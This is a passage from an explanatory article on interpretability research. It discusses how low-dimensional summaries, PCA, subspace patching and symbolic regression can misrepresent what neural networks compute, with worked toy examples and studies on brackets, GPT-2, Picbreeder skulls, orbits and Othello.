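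The circle of months remained even when the researchers removed all the direct associations between months from the data, because the use of many other words also depends on the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August", and associations like these are enough to put the months in order.

The proof applies to word vectors, but the predicted curves closely matched those in large language models. The proof is compatible with language models using the curves, and the interventions on line breaks and release years show that they do use some of them. A model also has to calculate a character count, because the count depends on the whole line so far. But the proof does rule out inferring an algorithm from the shape. Karkada and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which a Llama model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, so even a perfect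 circle of months doesn't prove that a model adds months like a clock.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In all these cases, researchers had to look beyond one layer to understand the computation. Kumar and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could show every neuron's behaviour in full. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's position (its horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre) and returning the pixel's colour. Plotting a neuron's activation at every position gives another picture, which shows everything the neuron does.

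One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. Random changes altered the networks' weights and gradually added neurons and connections. Over many generations, users arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into ordinary layers, gave a copy new random weights, and trained it with gradient descent, the usual method, to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

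The neurons in the Picbreeder network and the trained network show different patterns. In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear early and persist, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the patterns are irregular patches with fine detail that has little to do with a skull, and left-right symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the whole picture.

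Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it draws the two sides of the skull separately, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other. They call the alternative unified and factored. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a Picbreeder butterfly, noting that activations in the trained copy were asymmetrical and did not reflect the butterfly's main structures.

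Intrinsic dimension can't distinguish these networks. Two coordinates determine everything that happens in either one, so no layer can have an intrinsic dimension above 2. Their pictures are almost the same, so their maps from input to output are also about equally smooth. The networks differ in their intermediate steps, where the trained network's fine, irregular patterns change much more abruptly from pixel to pixel. This comparison suggests that low dimension doesn't guarantee an understandable computation, but smooth intermediate steps may still help.

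### How far does the skull generalise?

A simple rotation is unlikely to explain why the trained network looks disorganised. A 45° rotation made slant and thickness unreadable, so a rotation might also be hiding eyes and a mouth here. But Kumar and colleagues tried principal components and also changed weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the Picbreeder network still produced meaningful variations. Principal components could, however, miss a more meaningful set of directions.

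The two networks also differ in more than their training method. People chose the Picbreeder images at every step, and probably favoured networks whose random changes produced interesting pictures. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. The trained network had one fixed target, and nothing in its training rewarded the ability to produce other skulls. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that evolving networks toward a fixed picture also produced bloated networks. They suggest training one network on many skulls, which might lead it to learn symmetry or might only produce more fragments.

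Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can produce networks that are at least partly orderly. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the Picbreeder network's special pattern of connections, reset the other weights and trained them again. The retrained network was partly orderly, with many symmetrical neurons. They also started from a fully connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns clearer. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not help. The improvement also depended on the right number of layers for each picture.

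Their measure of success was the share of weights that someone could change slightly while a vision-language model still recognised the object. This is only a rough guide to interpretability, because a weight with no visible effect would also count.

Human choices may matter less for making a network robust to weight changes than for giving it weights that neatly control separate parts of the image. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), vision-language models replaced Picbreeder's users. The output of a skull network from this process changed fairly smoothly when its weights changed, and the network was much less fractured than the trained one. But no weight neatly controlled the mouth or eyes. The supply of orderly examples also remains narrow, since *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) takes its orderly networks from Picbreeder too.

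Kumar and colleagues also claim that large language models may be fractured. They report that GPT-3 (2020) correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but gave 10 instead of 9 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They call this clear evidence that it used different algorithms for different objects. But a single adding mechanism would make the same mistake if an earlier step passed it the wrong number of geese. GPT-4 answered both questions correctly, but we can't tell from correct answers whether it used the same algorithm for both, as the two skulls show. A better test would change the activations that carry one of the numbers in the pencil question, find the parts of the model that respond, and check whether the same parts do the addition in the geese question.

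## When does a low-dimensional summary of a model mislead?

Kumar and colleagues could show everything that happens inside their skull networks. Most networks are too large for that, so researchers simplify them before interpreting them, by keeping the leading principal components, sorting activations into clusters, or describing the model with a formula. The simplified version can be easy to understand and still describe a different computation from the one the model performs. Even an accurate estimate of dimension doesn't prevent this, because it gives the number of directions but not which ones the model uses.

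### A gate and a badge

In an invented example, a network opens a gate for visitors who wear a badge. One layer holds two numbers, a and b. a is 7 by day and −7 at night, while b is 1 if the visitor wears a badge and −1 otherwise. The gate opens when b is positive. Half the visitors come by day, half wear badges, and the two are unrelated. The variance of a is therefore 49 and that of b is 1, so the first principal component is a, with 98% of the total variance.

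At the usual threshold of 95% of variance, the linear dimension is 1. An analyst who keeps only the first component replaces *b* with its average, 0. The gate then never opens, and half the decisions are wrong. Removing *a* instead would leave every decision unchanged. The analyst can discover the mistake by deleting the discarded component from the running network and checking whether the output changes.

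That check can fail if the data are too uniform. Suppose that in the analyst's records, everyone with a badge came by day and everyone without one came at night. The only points are (7, 1) and (−7, −1), so one component holds all the variance, and a network reduced to that component makes every decision correctly. Then someone with a badge arrives at night, at (−7, 1). Projecting this point onto the line through the other two gives (−6.72, −0.96). The full network opens the gate, but the simplified one keeps it shut. To find this error, the analyst needs data that include people with badges at night or people without badges by day.

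### Brackets in unfamiliar patterns

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, looked for such errors in trained transformers. The main task was to predict closing brackets in strings such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The transformer had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer seemed to compute the nesting depth, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

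After training on 200,000 strings, the model was perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing appeared in the training data. It was nearly perfect on new patterns and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting than in training.

The researchers then simplified the second attention head, which compares vectors called queries (for the current position) and keys (for earlier positions). They collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings and found their leading directions with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. They projected all queries and keys onto these directions and ran the model again. In another version, they clustered the vectors and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.

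With only 4 of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model matched the full model's predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns but differed considerably on unfamiliar ones. Clustering produced a similar gap. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the full model handled well.

The simplified head often chose a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number, so it still distinguished odd depths from even ones but had lost some of the finer detail. Familiar strings rarely required that detail, which may explain why the simplified model generalised less well than the real one. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the real one generalises.

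Another simplification caused the opposite error. It made the attention head, which normally mixes information from several positions, attend only to the position with the highest score. The simplified version matched the model on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but did slightly better than the model on deeper strings. A summary that matches the model on one kind of unfamiliar data can therefore differ from it on another.

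Friedman and colleagues also trained larger transformers on a more practical task, predicting the next character of Java functions, and then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals' predictions more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The match was not clearly worse on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because nearby text in real code often shows which bracket is right.

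The largest gap involved words that had appeared earlier in the function. With only 16 of one head's 64 dimensions kept, agreement on these words fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in other languages. The head appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. An analyst who could test only on Java would already have seen a problem from the 75% agreement. The bracket task is more worrying because a summary with only four dimensions looked almost perfect.

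The models were small, and each test simplified only one component. The researchers suggest that choosing the directions from more varied data might close some of the gaps. But the analyst would have to know in advance which kinds of variety matter, and so still needs to compare the simplified and full models on kinds of input that weren't used to build the summary.

### Prominent features and important ones

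The gate network's decisive number has little variance by design, but training can also produce this pattern. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to answer two unrelated questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the number of 1s among four other entries was odd.

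The network learned to give both the easy and the hard answer with perfect accuracy on new lists. It computed each from a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before the output, so both answers had the same role in that layer. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy answer accounted for more than 50% of the layer's variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

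With only the first two principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard question were no better than guesses. Its answers to the hard question rose above chance only with four or more components. A plot of the first two components showed two neat clusters, one for each answer to the easy question, and no sign that the network was computing anything else. Adding more easy questions pushed the hard one into later components.

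Interventions confirmed that the network used both features. Shifting the activations along the direction for one question reversed every answer to that question without changing the other answers. A smaller shift was enough to reverse the answers to the hard question.

Part of the difference arises because the network learns the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature. For example, "exactly one of X and Y" can be computed as "X or Y but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". A network that mixes such methods spreads the variance over more directions. Features present in 10% of the inputs also had less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the network had learned all of them perfectly.

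Complex features aren't always faint, so an analyst can't correct for this bias by assuming they are. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Faint components also aren't usually important. In the network with two questions, only two dimensions of the last layer affected the answers. Lampinen and colleagues also deliberately made the two questions equally important. In a study they cite of a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, simpler features tended to matter more to the decisions, so variance may be a better guide to importance in such networks.

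The same bias affects comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis measures how far apart every pair of inputs is in each network, then checks whether the two sets of distances match. By this measure, a network that computed both easy and hard features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy features and very different from one that computed only the hard features. Two networks that computed the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed easy ones.

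An analyst could expose the problem by deleting the discarded components and measuring each behaviour separately. Intervening on the retained components would not expose it, because changing the easy direction has exactly the expected effect, and the analyst might stop there. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers often use PCA or regression to choose what to intervene on, so a successful intervention shows that a feature matters but not that the list of features is complete. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because their training rewards them most for reproducing high-variance features.

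In principle, the relationship between a representation and a computation can be much harder to see. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step follows clear rules, but the intermediate values look meaningless to anyone without the key. The method is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason to expect networks to use simpler formats.

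### A change that works through an unused path

Interventions can also point to the wrong place. In subspace patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs and replaces the part of one input's activations that lies along a chosen direction with the matching part from the other. If the output changes as expected, the researcher may conclude that the model stores the relevant information along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed why this can be wrong, using a network with three hidden units:

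h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃.

The network copies its input x to the output through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

If the input is 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). Suppose we patch in the value for an input of 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. This adds 2 to each of those units and gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, but it takes the difference between the inputs from h₁ and changes the output through h₂, a unit that the network never normally uses.

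Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model read that Mary and John went to a store, then had to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that a feedforward layer between them, which processes each word separately, contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that layer for a direction that, when patched, would make the model favour "John". They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, for comparison.

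The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model favoured the wrong name on average.

| Activations replaced | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the chosen direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along that direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All of them | −8% | 123.6% |

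A disconnected direction is one that cannot affect the output, like h₁. The feedforward layer turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so it has at least 2,304 such directions. For the residual stream, the researchers used an approximation based on three attention heads. Most of the effect in the feedforward layer depended on the disconnected part, and replacing all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers could find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is weak evidence that the layer learned anything about the names.

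In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which some of them had developed. They object that removing the disconnected part can also make a correct direction fail. In the three-unit network, removing that part from the direction of h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along the result moves the output from 1 to only 1.8.

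This figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, the output reaches 5 for both the correct direction and the misleading one. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one only 20%. Either way, we can't use the test to identify the correct direction in this network, so the objection holds there.

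Replacing the whole suspect component is a better check. If h₁ and h₂ form one component, replacing both gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. The feedforward layer in GPT-2 failed this check too, at −8%. The line-break interventions by Gurnee and colleagues, however, worked with both the whole activation and its six-dimensional part. A component could also fail because it contains two real effects that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect to find misleading directions in nearly every feedforward layer between two communicating components.

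Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in the feedforward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 75% for the residual stream. They regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so patching one is significant if it removes almost half of a preference. They had also tested the direction on new names and sentence templates. In a second experiment, which made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only insert the other answer. Their reply weakens the evidence that researchers are often misled in practice, but a successful patch still isn't enough to locate a feature.

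### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

The most compact summary of a model is a formula. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², describes these orbits completely, but accurate predictions don't establish that it also describes the model.

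To test this, Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on examples of the true force and examined its predictions for other cases. It predicted the forces in our solar system poorly. They then used a program to search for a short formula that fit the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was sensible. In one, the force was proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the researchers trained a different model directly on the masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time.

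They ran a related test on the board game Othello and compared the trained models with untrained ones. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board and trained the models on some examples. A model that represents the board should give the same label to games that reach the same board, and often different labels to games that reach different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, and an untrained one scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one scored 0.84.

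Without the untrained network for comparison, 0.70 might have looked like evidence that the transformer had learned the board. Four other types of network improved on the first measure after training, but all got worse on the second. The trained models tended to treat boards as alike if the same next moves were legal on them, and predicting a legal move requires no other information about the board.

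These tests change the model by training it further. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that this can corrupt the physics the model has already learned. A poor result after such training is therefore weaker evidence about the original model than a poor result from a probe or intervention that leaves the weights unchanged.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) probed the original orbit model and found that its representation of position wasn't smooth. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so neighbouring positions began with unrelated vectors. After training, a linear probe recovered position from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A model without accurate positions can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

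Liu and colleagues trained new transformers that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so a small change in position was a small change in the input. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up when the model continued an orbit. With both changes, the transformers predicted orbits more accurately than versions with bins. But what they represented depended on how many earlier positions they could see:

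| Positions visible | Probe for force, R² | Probe for the shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Simple physics makes this result plausible. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt².

A model given two positions also needs the acceleration, which gravity determines, to predict the next one. A model given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it without calculating the acceleration. The models with longer histories also predicted better, so choosing the most accurate model would have meant choosing one that represented force less precisely. Smooth inputs made positions available to both kinds of model but didn't determine how the models used them.

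An R² of 0.9 for force could easily mislead someone who had only the model with 100 positions. Force depends on position, which the model receives directly, so a probe may partly recover force from any network that preserves its input. Probing an untrained transformer would show how much of the 0.9 comes about this way.

The evidence that the short-history model uses Newton's law is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and simulated only one planet around a sun of fixed mass. This is an easier problem than the varied solar systems that Vafa and colleagues used. A stronger test would change the represented force mid-run and check whether the planet's predicted motion changes as Newton's law requires.
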